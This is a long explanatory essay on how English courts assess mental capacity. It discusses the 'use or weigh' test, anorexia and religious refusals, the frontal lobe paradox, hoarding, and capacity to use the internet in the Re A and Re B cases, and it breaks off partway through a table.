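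One exception concerned a man with vascular dementia who had given more than £500,000 to a legal secretary. Experts put forward 20 pieces of test evidence. A psychologist used tests of knowledge, word-finding and estimation to argue that the man could not take in new information and that his everyday reasoning was grossly abnormal. The judge found this the most compelling evidence and ruled accordingly. But the experts disagreed about whether tiredness, or a habit of giving stock answers, had lowered some of his scores, and the judge had to settle that without a test.

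McWilliams and colleagues were surprised that the MacCAT-T and similar tools hardly ever appear, and hope that better measures could make assessments more objective. But the judges' caution is understandable. A low score shows that someone resembles people who lack capacity, while the court has to decide whether one particular person can make one particular decision. The MacCAT-T is also about treatment, while many of the court's cases are about where to live, whom to see or how to spend money. Tests are weakest on "use or weigh", where judges most need help. McWilliams and colleagues found only isolated cases in which anyone had used a structured measure to assess it.

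## Does the "use or weigh" test depend on the assessor's values?

Interview scores are weak evidence of whether someone can use or weigh information, so judges mostly have to decide that for themselves. In July 1996 a hospital asked the High Court to let it perform a caesarean on a woman in labour. She had already had one and said she would rather die than have another. The obstetrician thought the baby would survive only if he operated within the hour, but he considered the woman fully competent. Mr Justice Johnson, who had very little time or information, disagreed. He reasoned that a patient who could talk as if she accepted her own death could not weigh things up properly. She then changed her mind and consented. In the Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997), Lady Justice Butler-Sloss questioned whether Johnson had any evidence for rejecting the obstetrician's opinion.

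Johnson was supposed to ignore what the woman chose and look only at how she chose it. But he inferred a fault in her reasoning from the choice itself, because he could not see how anyone who had weighed death properly would accept it. Critics of the test argue that every assessor faces the same problem, because finding that someone has failed to weigh a fact requires some idea of how much it ought to weigh.

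### Giving a fact no weight

Defenders of the test can reply that being unable to weigh a fact differs from giving it no weight, a distinction MacDonald drew when he let C refuse dialysis. On this neutral reading, the assessor looks for an obstacle that keeps the fact out of the person's thinking, which requires no opinion about what the person should decide.

Suppose Ruth, a Jehovah's Witness, is bleeding heavily after giving birth and refuses a blood transfusion. She says that she will probably die without it, that her children will grow up without her, and that accepting blood would be disobeying God. The neutral reading lets her refuse, and the assessor needs no view about God. This is also the law, and *Re MB* confirmed that a competent woman's religious refusal stands even if she or her baby will die. Earlier, in 1992, an English judge had authorised a caesarean on a woman who objected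 on religious grounds, about twenty minutes after the hearing began. Nobody represented her, and nobody seems to have asked whether she had capacity. Butler-Sloss doubted that the decision was correct.

Ruth's case is complicated, though, because if the ban on blood is absolute for her, no medical benefit could outweigh it, and she may not be weighing anything in the ordinary sense. The same is true of a man who would never kill a stranger to save himself. Nobody wants to call either of them incapable, so the neutral reading has to allow for absolute rules. But a woman with anorexia may also have an absolute rule against gaining weight. An assessor using the neutral reading has to distinguish her from Ruth without assuming that obeying God is a better reason than staying thin.

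In *Re MB* itself, the standard was the patient's own wishes. Miss MB was about 23 and 40 weeks pregnant, and her baby was lying feet first. The doctors estimated that a vaginal birth carried a 50 per cent risk to the baby but little danger to Miss MB. She agreed to a caesarean and signed the consent form more than once, but she was terrified of needles. She refused blood tests and an injected anaesthetic, then accepted anaesthetic by mask. On the evening of 18 February she climbed onto the operating table, saw the mask and pushed it away. A judge authorised the operation that night, and the Court of Appeal dismissed her appeal at about one in the morning. Later that morning she signed another form and cooperated fully, and the surgeon delivered a healthy boy.

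Miss MB's psychiatrist testified that in the moment of panic the needle or mask "dominated her thinking" and left her unable to consider anything else. The court did not have to decide how bad an injection is, because Miss MB wanted the caesarean and the panic was stopping her from getting it. Butler-Sloss added that fear of an operation can be a rational reason to refuse one, and that fear removes capacity only when it paralyses the will. If Miss MB had considered the risk to the baby and still preferred a vaginal birth, the doctors could only have tried to persuade her.

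Butler-Sloss's judgment still allows the assessor's values to affect the result. She held that an irrational decision does not in itself prove incapacity but may be evidence of it. She defined an irrational decision as one that flouts logic or "accepted moral standards" so badly that no sensible person could have reached it. An assessor who treats a breach of accepted moral standards as evidence of incapacity is no longer neutral, even if he treats it as only one piece of evidence.

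### Anorexia and pathological values

Anorexia is a harder case than needle phobia because the patient's fear and her aims can lead to the same choice. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues studied this in *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa* (2006). They interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and gave the patients the MacCAT-T and five short questionnaires about their symptoms.

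Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) summarise the findings in *Appreciating Anorexia*. The patients generally understood the disorder and its dangers and could reason about treatment. They usually did not deny being ill or have distorted beliefs about what treatment would do. Yet some said they knew they might die, and would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting. The MacCAT-T did not register this as a problem. Tan and her colleagues suggested that such patients might have "pathological values", meaning values that come from the disorder, and that these might be relevant to competence.

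Grisso and Appelbaum replied that the study develops the idea of appreciation and does not call for a new element in the test. This works for some of what the patients said. A girl who is sure that she would feel disgusting at a normal weight is making a prediction about herself that her illness may have distorted. It works less well for a girl who predicts everything correctly and still prefers death. In *Studying Penguins to Understand Birds*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues treated the label as less important than whether reasons like these justify overriding a refusal, and how to describe those reasons without letting doctors override anyone whose choice seems bad for her. They agreed that it would be unwise to rush to change the MacCAT-T.

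Ten interviews, some with children, can show that such reasoning exists but not how common it is. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a larger study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia. Clinicians judged that 24 of the women had diminished capacity, and 25 did according to the MacCAT-T. So the MacCAT-T does find diminished capacity in some people with anorexia, but the similar totals do not prove that it picked out the same women as the clinicians did.

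Pathological values are hard to identify. If a value counts as pathological because it is strange or dangerous, the assessor is applying his own values, and Ruth's values could count as pathological too. If it counts because an illness produced it, the assessor has to explain why the cause matters. After a severe depression, a man may become devout or give up his career to care for others. His illness may have produced these new values, but few people would want to take away his right to make his own decisions.

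Doctors seem to let their view of a patient's values affect their finding. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians who treat eating disorders, using a written case of a patient who refuses treatment. In Japan 23 per cent thought that such patients lack capacity, compared with 32 per cent in the UK and 35 per cent in the United States. All the doctors read the same case, so differences between patients cannot explain the disagreement. Those who found capacity impaired put significantly more emphasis on "psychopathological values", but the survey cannot show whether this emphasis led to the finding, since a doctor may decide that a patient lacks capacity and then look for the reason.

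### Two judgments on anorexia

Up to and including a 2025 case about a woman known as Patricia, no published judgment had found that a patient with longstanding anorexia had capacity to refuse food. Judges have reached that result in different ways.

ER, whose case came to court in 2021, was 49 and had had anorexia since her teens. Her kidneys had failed, and everyone agreed that she could make her own decisions about dialysis. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Mental Health Trust v ER and An NHS Foundation Trust* reports that Mrs Justice Lieven spoke to her, found her articulate and insightful, and suspected that she could decide about her anorexia too. ER disliked eating disorder units because the other patients were much younger and staff pressed her to eat large meals, reasons that Lieven called "perfectly rational".

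Two psychiatrists thought that ER could not weigh the information. One of them, Dr Cahill, pointed out that ER, whose body mass index (BMI) was around 10, believed that about 12.8 would be safe, when a healthy adult's is at least 18.5. ER also believed, against the evidence, that she was eating enough to gain weight. An assessor can identify these factual mistakes without judging her values. But Cahill also argued that ER's previous admissions had not traumatised her and had left her stronger, so anorexic thinking was very likely behind her refusal to go back. That inference is much weaker, because plenty of people refuse to return to a place that did them good, and ER had explained why she refused. Lieven reluctantly accepted the psychiatrists' evidence, partly out of respect for their experience, and then decided that forcing treatment on ER would not be in her best interests.

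Patricia was 25, had had anorexia since she was about ten, and weighed about 19 kilograms when her family went to court. In the Court of Protection's *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025), nobody disputed that there was reason to believe she lacked capacity to decide about treatment. Mrs Justice Arbuthnot based her finding on the physical effects of starvation. She had heard unchallenged evidence that the brain shrinks as anorexia progresses, and she noted that in 2023 Patricia had been able to conduct her court case at some times but not when her weight had fallen. On this approach, a judge has to decide whether starvation has left the patient unable to use or weigh information, but not whether thinness is worth dying for.

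Dr Ibrahim, the psychiatrist Patricia's family relied on, said that values driven by the illness do not come from the patient's authentic self. Arbuthnot remarked that Patricia had been ill since about the age of ten, so it would be hard to separate those values from her authentic self. Unlike Miss MB's, Patricia's own aims did not settle the matter. She wanted to live and to walk again, which required her to gain weight, but she also told her doctors that she did not want a complete cure, only to live with anorexia at a somewhat higher weight. An assessor who treats her wish to live as authentic, but not her fear of food, is choosing between her wishes for her. According to Hill Dickinson's *Court of Protection considers interaction between Mental Health Act and Mental Capacity*, Patricia later asked the court to rule that she does have capacity to decide whether to accept calories.

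The case of Ms X gives the neutral reading some support. She had anorexia and drank heavily, and both were shortening her life. Two doctors thought she could not decide about treatment for anorexia but could weigh the decision to drink. 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024) quotes their explanation that her drinking was "responsive to events", meaning that she seemed to choose when to drink more or less. If the doctors had simply been reacting to the danger, they would have found that she lacked capacity for both decisions. However, responsiveness does not distinguish anorexia from religion, since Ruth's refusal of blood would not respond to events either.

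### Hidden and open values

The philosopher Natalie Banner argued in *Unreasonable Reasons* (2012) that no assessor can apply "use or weigh" without making normative judgements about how people ought to think. The assessor has to decide whether the patient is responding properly to evidence, whether her values make sense as reasons, and whether her emotions fit the situation. Banner wanted clinicians to recognise that they were using these standards, though she did not think anyone could turn them into a checklist.

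In a paper the following year, Banner and the psychiatrist George Szmukler suggested how to do this fairly. They borrowed the principle of charity from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret other people only by assuming that most of their beliefs are reasonable. The assessor should try hard to make sense of a strange choice in light of the person's other beliefs and concerns, and doubt the person's capacity only if that fails. Ruth passes easily, because her refusal fits the rest of her life. The assessor still judges the person's values, but largely by that person's own standards. The method works less well for someone like Patricia, whose therapist described anorexia as woven into her sense of self, because the illness may itself make her refusal of food fit the rest of her life.

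In *Hidden Substance* (2013), Fabian Freyenhagen and Tom O'Shea examined value-neutral conditions that a philosopher might add to the test. These require that a person's wishes are consistent, express her identity, cohere with one another, are free of compulsion, or are ones she does not feel alienated from. They argued that a person can meet such conditions even when mental disorder undermines her autonomy. A severely depressed man who thinks he deserves to die may be consistent about it. Anyone who still says that he cannot decide for himself is relying on a view about what is worth caring about, which the neutral language hides.

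Other critics think the standard model tests the wrong abilities. Charland (2006), in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, objected that the instrument leaves out emotion, and therefore value. Ordinary decision theory assumes that people rank outcomes by how much they want them, but the MacCAT-T does not assess this ranking, so a patient whose ranking has gone badly wrong can still score well. In slides titled *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion*, he set out a hypothesis, developed with Tan and two of her colleagues, that anorexia is a passion, meaning a long-lasting emotional state that centres on a fixed idea and organises a person's whole life. This describes many patients well, but it also describes some monks and mountaineers, so having such a passion does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity.

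*The ability to value*, published in 2024, proposes adding a criterion based on the patient's ability to value, which would avoid judging what the patient values. It objects to the concept of "pathological values" on the grounds that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. The proposal starts from the fact that many patients with anorexia have conflicting values, such as wanting both to be thin and to stay alive. Conflict alone cannot be enough to show incapacity, since anyone with a hard choice to make has conflicting values.

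Camillia Kong argues in *Mental Capacity in Relationship* (2017) that it is a mistake to look only at the individual's mind. Other people, including the assessor, can strengthen or weaken someone's ability to make decisions. A patient who expects an argument may repeat a fixed position that she would have questioned with someone she trusted. Kong therefore wants assessors to examine their own assumptions and how they conduct the conversation. This is good advice, and close to the Act's duty of support, but it creates a difficulty, because an assessor who thinks a marriage is damaging someone's judgement needs some idea of what a good marriage is like.

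Freyenhagen and O'Shea concluded that values will influence the assessment anyway, so it is better to state them. They wanted the standards to be transparent and open to democratic challenge, and they urged caution because of psychiatry's history. (American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.) There is a strong practical case for openness, because stated values are easier to challenge in court. A barrister has little to attack if a psychiatrist writes only that a patient "cannot weigh" the risk of death. If the psychiatrist instead writes that no one in her position could reasonably prefer death to gaining ten kilograms, her barrister can argue that people have accepted death for stranger reasons, and the judge can decide whether the law allows the psychiatrist to rely on such a view.

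But openness could also make matters worse. Once assessors are allowed to say that some values disqualify a person, they might say it more often, and little would be left of the unwise-decision rule. Even if the claim of neutrality is only half true, patients can hold assessors to it, as C's lawyers did. So there is good reason to keep the neutral reading as the rule. That reading is enough for the cases of Ruth and Miss MB, and for ER's mistakes about her weight. An assessor who has to go beyond it, as some of Patricia's doctors did, should say so and explain why.

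### The reasons courts give

Judges are not yet very open about their reasoning. *Broad concepts and messy realities* draws on the analysis of 131 judgments in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021). That analysis identified nine kinds of reason in 1,416 passages where a judge or an expert explained why someone could or could not decide. Only 372 of the passages referred explicitly to "use or weigh".

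| Reason: whether the person could... | Share of all passages | Share of "use or weigh" passages |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciate that the information applied to them | 41% | 45% |
| Grasp information or concepts | 20% | 7% |
| Reason, for example by comparing pros and cons | 15% | 32% |
| Remember | 14% | 4% |
| Imagine unfamiliar options | 8% | 11% |
| Value or care about relevant things | 4% | 8% |
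| Give coherent reasons | 4% | 3% |
| Think without acting on impulse | 2% | 4% |
| Express a stable preference | 2% | 1% |

(The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because some passages gave more than one reason.)

Appreciation was the most common reason, although Parliament left it out of the Act. In 42 per cent of passages, nobody linked the reason to any of the Act's four abilities. Values accounted for 4 per cent of passages overall but 28 per cent of those about people with eating disorders, though these came from only five people. Kane and colleagues separate being unable to value something from having different values. Their example of the inability is a compulsion to avoid calories that had become "the card that trumps all others", and their example of different values is C, who gave her prognosis no weight. Someone still has to decide which description fits a person like Ruth,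 whose faith also overrides every other consideration.

The study shows how judges and experts justify their conclusions, which may differ from how they reach them. An expert who is appalled by a refusal can still justify a finding of incapacity in terms of appreciation. Judges accepted at least some of the expert evidence in 90 per cent of the cases that had any, so an expert's values can easily influence a judgment. As a modest remedy, *Broad concepts and messy realities* recommends that assessors keep "understand" for grasping information and name the specific inability whenever they rely on "use or weigh". The nine kinds also leave out the influence of other people, which Kong would treat as close to central. Kane and colleagues dropped a tenth category for this influence because of its legal complexity, and *Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity* (Ariyo, Kane and colleagues,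 2023) later gave it a separate content analysis.

### "Lack of insight"

About one passage in six in Kane and colleagues' study concerned insight into a condition or the care it requires. The legal scholar Paula Case had earlier found that a third of 57 health and welfare judgments from 2007 to 2015 mentioned a "lack of insight", according to *Taking capacity seriously*.

Saying that a patient "lacks insight" can mean that she does not know she is ill, that she rejects her diagnosis by name, that she underestimates a risk, or merely that she refuses medication. Only some of these affect her ability to make the decision. Doctors have little reason to comment on the insight of a patient who agrees with them, so they can end up treating disagreement as a symptom. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a similar complaint about circular reasoning,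 in which assessors presume incapacity from the anorexia itself and do not engage with the patient's reasons.

Mrs Justice Theis considered how insight relates to capacity in *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* (39 Essex Chambers, *Mental Capacity Report*, 2025). The court must first decide whether the person can make the decision, and a clinician's remark about insight does not settle that. Similarly, national guidance for health and social care staff in England requires practitioners who rely on a lack of insight to record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's capacity.

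This is usually possible when the problem is real. One of Patricia's doctors said that she lacked insight into the risk of dying. The explanation was that she had survived at the same very low weight for a long time, so she did not expect to die. That is a specific belief about a specific danger. Her doctors could show her why it was wrong and see whether she could take that in, and her lawyers could dispute whether it was wrong.

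## What if someone explains a decision well but cannot act on it?

Patricia's doctors could point to a mistaken belief about her risk of dying. Other people describe the facts accurately, give good reasons, and set out a workable plan, but then repeatedly do something else.

Neil Marsh is a fictional former site manager, aged 46, who damaged the front of his brain in a fall from scaffolding three years ago. His benefits arrive every second Friday. He is behind with his rent, and his council wants to know whether he can manage his own money. On Friday morning he tells a social worker, correctly, that he could lose his flat if he misses another payment. He says that he will pay the rent before he buys anything else, then have two pints and go home. By Sunday he has spent the money, mostly in the pub, without paying the rent. On Monday he explains exactly what went wrong and proposes the same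 plan. This has happened on seven of his last eight paydays.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern the frontal lobe paradox, or the knowing-doing dissociation. According to the British Psychological Society's *Parliament and the 'Frontal Lobe Paradox'* (2018), it can follow a stroke, an infection or a blow to the head, and clinicians have also seen it in some dementias and in people with long-standing, poorly controlled diabetes.

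### Why an interview can hide the problem

Executive function covers the skills people use to plan, get started, keep a goal in mind, hold back an impulse and notice when something is going wrong. These skills depend heavily on the frontal lobes of the brain. *Decisions Decisions Decisions* (Ryan Morgan, 2020) describes how people with executive dysfunction, an impairment of these skills, often manage familiar tasks but not new ones, make plausible promises, and leave jobs unfinished.

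Language and verbal reasoning often survive the injury, so Neil sounds much as he always did. In the interview, the social worker also helps with things he now finds hard by choosing a quiet room, raising the subject of rent, setting out the options and bringing him back when he wanders off the point. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, suggest that such patients may do well in an office because the task and its rules are clear, but struggle with everyday tasks that have no clear rules. In the pub nobody mentions the rent, so Neil has to remember it himself, connect it with the round he is about to buy, and stop himself buying it.

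The Act's duty of support can make this problem harder to spot. A good assessor breaks the information into small steps, which gives Neil even more of the organisation he lacks. That is fair if he will have the same help on payday, but otherwise she is assessing a much easier decision than the one he will face.

### What the neuropsychology shows

One of the best-known patients, an accountant called EVR in the literature, had surgery that removed parts of both frontal lobes. His IQ stayed above 130, and he scored well even on tests of executive function. But he could no longer do his job adequately, and fairly simple everyday tasks took him hours.

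Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess measured this kind of failure in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). They studied three people with frontal injuries. All three did well on tests of general ability, and two also did well on a range of tests that psychologists thought sensitive to frontal damage. The patients had to run simple errands in a shopping street while following a few rules, and in a second task, divide their time among several easy jobs at a desk. All three had severe difficulty with both tasks and typically spent too long on one job. Poor motivation and forgotten instructions did not explain the results. Shallice and Burgess proposed that the patients formed intentions but could not reactivate them later unless something in front of them reminded them.

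This fits Neil's evenings quite well, although, unlike the errands, they also involve alcohol. The patients also failed the desk task, which was indoors, so an assessor may be able to see the problem in an office, as long as she leaves the patient to organise his own time.

Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical assessment of decision-making capacity in acquired brain injury with personality change*, interviewed six patients in depth. They found that such patients can be aware of their deficits and can think about their own states of mind. But this awareness may not be "online", meaning it may not affect a decision while the person is making it. Neil can tell the social worker that he gets carried away in pubs, but knowing this does not help him that night. Owen and his colleagues thought a clinician could assess this at interview by asking how the person's awareness of his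 problems affects particular decisions. Six interviews can show how the failure works, but not how common it is or how reliably other assessors would detect it.

Much of the recent concern comes from a 2018 article by the neuropsychologists Melanie George and Sam Gilbert, which argues a position and reports no new study. They warned that few professionals outside neuropsychology know about the paradox, and that the patients are often unaware of their own problems. An assessor may therefore accept a confident refusal of care from someone who cannot judge what care they need. The British Psychological Society quotes their conclusion that these patients particularly need advocacy but are often the least likely to receive it.

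Newstead and colleagues searched for the evidence behind such warnings and found only 28 relevant documents among more than 20,000 search results. Of these, 22 were academic texts, half of them well over 30 years old. Recent position articles tended to cite earlier position articles, sometimes by the same people. Newstead and colleagues accept that standard tests can miss frontal deficits, but they do not think the research is yet a sound basis for changing the law. The case studies show that someone can talk well and function badly, but a social worker cannot use them to judge how likely this is for the next person she meets with a head injury.

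### How the problem enters the Act's test

The Act does not mention executive function. Its test is whether a person can make a decision, and people can make decisions that they are unable to carry out. Ms B, for example, decided to have her ventilator switched off although she could not do it herself. A 2011 research paper on self-neglect, which introduced many social workers to the idea of "executive capacity", described capacity as including "the ability to execute the decision", but this is broader than the legal test.

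Executive dysfunction is usually relevant to the "use or weigh" part of the capacity test. Neil has to be able to use the information about his rent when he decides what to spend, and he makes that decision at the bar. If the rent does not come to mind there, or comes to mind but cannot affect what he does, he cannot use that information, even if he used it well on Friday morning.

The Act's test concerns a person's ability "at the material time". Cameron and Codling report in *When mental capacity assessments must delve beneath what people say* that many professionals wrongly take this to mean only the time of the interview. That reading works for a decision the person makes there and then, such as accepting help with washing or signing a will. But someone who manages his own money or medication has to apply the information repeatedly after the assessor has left.

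People fail to carry out their plans for many ordinary reasons, most of which have nothing to do with capacity. The table lists what the social worker might find if she looked into Neil's paydays.

| Why the rent went unpaid | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|
| Executive dysfunction | Neil did not think of the rent until Sunday. He also burns his dinner and misses football matches he was looking forward to, and all of this began after the fall. |
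| Weakness of will | He thought of the rent, knew he would regret spending it, and bought another round. On other nights he stops when he has a strong enough reason. |
| Habit | He spent his wages in the same way for years before the fall. |
| A change of mind | He can say when he decided that something else mattered more, and why. |
| An insincere promise | He told the social worker what she wanted to hear, and told his friends that he had no intention of paying. |

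The burnt dinners and missed matches are useful evidence because Neil gains nothing from them, whereas a man who fails only when there is a drink in front of him may simply want the drink. Still, injury and desire can both play a part. An injury may weaken a man's self-control without destroying it, so that he finds it much harder than other people to stop but sometimes manages. That difficulty alone would not meet the Act's test, which requires an inability.

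### Three judgments

*TB v KB and LH* (2019) concerned P, a 75-year-old man with long-standing alcohol problems. His family feared that a friend who cared for him was abusing him financially. During the litigation, P dismissed his solicitors and wanted to represent himself. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Executive dysfunction under the judicial spotlight* describes how Mr Justice MacDonald, who had decided C's dialysis case, found that P lacked capacity to conduct the proceedings.

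P was charming in court and asked the judge, MacDonald, whether he had had a good lunch. But neuropsychological tests had found defects in his memory and executive function, and an expert, Dr Barker, described "glaringly obvious occasions" when P had failed to bring to mind what he needed for a decision. MacDonald accepted Barker's view that conducting a case requires a person to recall information, take advice and make decisions as events unfold. Another expert said that a few strategies could compensate for P's poor memory, but far fewer for his executive problems. MacDonald found that P's memory problems prevented him from retaining information, and his executive problems prevented him from using or weighing it. Because P had both problems, the case is an imperfect guide for someone like Neil, whose memory is fine.

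*Sunderland City Council v AS* (2020) concerned a man with a brain injury, a mild learning disability and bipolar disorder. An expert, Dr Stephanie Hill, first thought that AS had capacity when he was calm and lost it when he was agitated. She then took account of guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises health and care services in England. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Capacity and executive (dys)function*, NICE cautions that an interview may not give a full picture of someone with executive dysfunction, and that assessors may also need to observe how the person makes decisions in the real world. Hill concluded that AS permanently lacked capacity to decide about his home, care, contact with others and the litigation, and Mr Justice Cobb agreed.

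Hill said that she had given too much weight to AS's ability to discuss the details of care plans. He thought in concrete terms about the immediate moment, and did not grasp how care contributed to his overall well-being. Her revised view avoids the odd result that a man can decide about each part of his care but not about the whole. But it also requires him to understand more. Many people choose a home for its bedroom and its bus route, without any concept of an overarching structure. By the end of the evidence, all the parties agreed that AS lacked capacity, including the Official Solicitor, who represented him, so no party remained to argue this point.

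In *Warrington Borough Council v Y* (2023), the experts disagreed about Y, an autistic woman in her early twenties who had suffered a severe brain injury in a road accident. The case concerned whether she could decide where to live and what care to have. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Executive capacity and the Court of Protection* sets out the two opinions. The neuropsychologist, Dr Todd, thought that Y had executive dysfunction and that the frontal lobe paradox explained why she did better in interviews than in daily life. The neuropsychiatrist, Dr Grace, thought that anxiety and autistic traits caused Y to take risks, mainly when she was highly agitated, and that she had done so before the accident. Other people also make harmful decisions when they are anxious or angry.

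Mr Justice Hayden ruled that executive dysfunction and the frontal lobe paradox are not "synonymous with the functional test for mental capacity". They are clinical ideas, and the Act sets the legal test. He said the same of insight, which every adult lacks at times. An expert who diagnoses executive dysfunction must therefore still show which of the Act's four abilities the person lacks for the decision in question.

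Hayden thought that Todd had done this. Nobody disputed the brain injury, which was visible on scans. Todd thought that Y's difficulties were present even when she was calm, and that they impaired her ability to think through consequences and so to weigh information about her care. The accounts of a witness known as F fitted Todd's explanation better than Grace's. Hayden found that Y lacked capacity for both decisions, but he took seriously Grace's warning that a failure to turn knowledge into action is not always pathological. He also saw signs that Y was improving, and said that those around her had to give her "a scaffolding of support" to help her try to regain capacity.

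### Hoarding

People who hoard can also agree with an assessor and then do nothing. In *Hoarding behaviour and social care support*, Caerwynt and Deerfield (2026) define hoarding as being unable to throw possessions away and accumulating so many that they threaten the person's safety. It is a diagnosable condition closely linked to self-neglect. A woman might agree that the newspapers in her hall would trap her in a fire, promise to clear them by the weekend, and still have them all a month later.

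Her failure to clear the hall could have several causes. She may be unable to sort and plan. She may find parting with each newspaper so distressing that she can no longer take the danger into account, much as Miss MB could think of nothing but the mask. Or she may care more about the newspapers than about the risk, and have promised to clear the hall only to get rid of the visitor. An assessor who asks generally whether she "has capacity around hoarding" will probably not find out which explanation is right.

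Local Government Lawyer's *Hoarding and mental capacity* discusses a 2022 case about a 92-year-old woman with a hoarding disorder. The specific decision was whether she should leave her care home for a trial period in her own house, which the council considered too full to be safe. Someone might understand what a care home offers and still be unable to decide what to discard.

Courts have published few decisions on the subject. *Nottingham City Council v CD* (2026) is a recent one, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out* (2026) lists capacity and hoarding among the month's highlights. Anthony Collins' *Executive dysfunction and hoarding disorder* describes a report, made after a death to prevent others, in which a coroner asked for guidance on how capacity assessments should take account of executive dysfunction and on when to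 intervene if an adult hoards.

### Comparing words with deeds

Cameron and Codling recommend an "articulate/demonstrate" method, in which the person explains how he would make the decision and then shows it in practice. For Neil, the social worker could read his bank statements, ask his sister about paydays before and after the fall, and have an occupational therapist go shopping with him on a fixed budget. After a bad payday, she could go back and ask what he was thinking about at the bar.

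Observation can also mislead, because the therapist's presence may remind Neil of his budget, so he could do better with her than he would alone. She should say as little as possible, and the social worker should not rely on one trip.

Guidance from 39 Essex Chambers, which Cameron and Codling quote, allows a finding that someone lacks capacity because they cannot act on a decision they explain well only where there is "clearly documented evidence of repeated mismatch" between what the person says and does. One assessment will rarely be enough. A clinical report that mentions executive problems is not enough either, because many people with such problems can make a wide range of decisions.

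The duty of support also requires the social worker to try some help before she concludes that Neil cannot manage. A standing order could pay the rent on Friday morning, before he goes to the pub. Setting it up is a single decision that he can make in a quiet room with someone beside him, and he may well have capacity for it. If it works, he keeps his flat and can spend the rest of his money as he likes, even unwisely.

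Many assessors will need training to work this way. *Staff perceptions and capability in using the MCA to assess decision making*, an interview study of health and social care staff, suggests that social care staff in particular would benefit from guidance on assessing people who may be unable to use information outside the conversation. The British Psychological Society has asked that all social workers who assess capacity be trained in brain injury, and that every assessment include evidence of how the person copes with important everyday tasks.

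### Do enough bad choices add up to incapacity?

Someone who resolves every January to drink less, and doesn't, has a record of saying one thing and doing another. A council that disapproved of how a man lived could wait until he had broken enough promises, call the pattern executive dysfunction and take over his money. The rule that an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity would mean little if a series of them could. The reasoning can also be circular, if the failures are used as evidence of the dysfunction that is then used to explain them.

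Defenders of the method can reply that it measures Neil against his own plan, so the social worker doesn't need to judge how much he should drink. If he had said that he would rather drink than keep the flat, there would be no mismatch between his words and his spending. This is an advantage over asking whether he gives the risk of eviction enough weight. But under this method, a man who is ashamed of his drinking and promises to stop may lose control of his money, while one who defends his drinking may keep it. The method also assumes that Neil's promise was sincere, but people tend to make promises when they want an official to leave.

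The reply is convincing when there is evidence of the impairment apart from the bad choices. Y had an injury that showed on scans, and P had test results. In Neil's case, the evidence is the scaffolding accident, the change in his behaviour since then, and his failures at things he wanted to do. The reply is much less convincing for a heavy drinker or a hoarder with no known injury, when almost the only evidence is his broken promises. The assessor can ask for neuropsychological tests, but a good score would not rule out an impairment, as EVR's case shows. If she still cannot explain why he fails to do what he says he will, she has not shown that he lacks capacity, and under the presumption of capacity, the decision remains his.

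## When does someone have capacity to use the internet and social media?

People decide what to do online many times a day and usually alone, much as Neil decides at the bar how to spend his rent money, without a social worker beside him. In February 2019 Mr Justice Cobb, sitting in the Court of Protection, gave two judgments on how to assess whether someone has capacity to make these decisions. Later judges have largely followed them.

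### What happened to A and B

The first case, *Re A*, concerned a gay man of 21 with a learning disability. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for handling the internet* (2019) reports that while he was living alone, his parents found he was sharing intimate photographs and videos of himself on Facebook. Later, in supported housing, he searched compulsively for pornography when unsupervised and became interested in sites showing extreme sexual acts and child abuse. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Re A*, he had contacted many men, some of them known sex offenders, and a man had allegedly sought him out and raped him. When he lost the use of his own device for a time in May 2017, he got hold of a staff member's phone, quickly opened more than 150 extreme pornography sites and messaged the alleged rapist.

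*Re B* concerned a 31-year-old woman with a learning disability and epilepsy who lived with her family. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for social media and the internet* (2019) describes how she looked for a boyfriend by searching for men's first names and asking whoever replied whether he would be hers. She sent men intimate pictures and her address. She said she would not talk to a stranger, but she did not think someone she had met on Facebook was a stranger, and she thought people were good because they were messaging her. One man she met online, Mr C, was in his seventies and had convictions for several sex offences. She stayed overnight with him and wanted to live with him and have his baby.

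Cobb held that using the internet was a separate decision from those about care and contact with other people, for which judges already had lists of relevant information. If internet use were treated as part of care, a man who could not plan his own care might lose the internet as well, without anyone asking whether he could use it safely. Cobb thought this would be a serious loss, because the internet gives disabled people company, information and work that they may not be able to leave home to find. He also thought that it gives considerable scope for dangers such as grooming and exploitation, which may be less apparent when people meet in person. But he kept all uses of the internet together, because assessing someone separately for chatting, entertainment and looking things up would be impractical.

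### Six things to understand

Cobb tried to keep his list of relevant information short, because a finding of incapacity would considerably restrict a person's freedom. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re A; Re B* (2019) quotes the list in full. The table paraphrases it and adds the evidence about A, most of it from UK Human Rights Blog. The last entry comes from Tayler, a Court of Protection barrister writing for the Transparency Project, a legal education charity.

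| What the person must be able to understand | How A managed |
|---|---|
| 1. Other people, including strangers, may see what you share, and you may not know or be able to stop it. | Partial understanding |
| 2. Some sites have privacy and location settings that limit who sees your information and images. | Limited understanding |
| 3. Rude or offensive material that you post or share may upset people. | Partial understanding |
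| 4. People you meet online may lie about who they are, and a "friend" may not be friendly. | Could not understand this |
| 5. Some of them may exploit you sexually, financially, emotionally or physically, or want to harm you. | Poor understanding |
| 6. Looking at or sharing extremely rude or offensive material may get you into trouble with the police. | Could not read or understand warnings about content |

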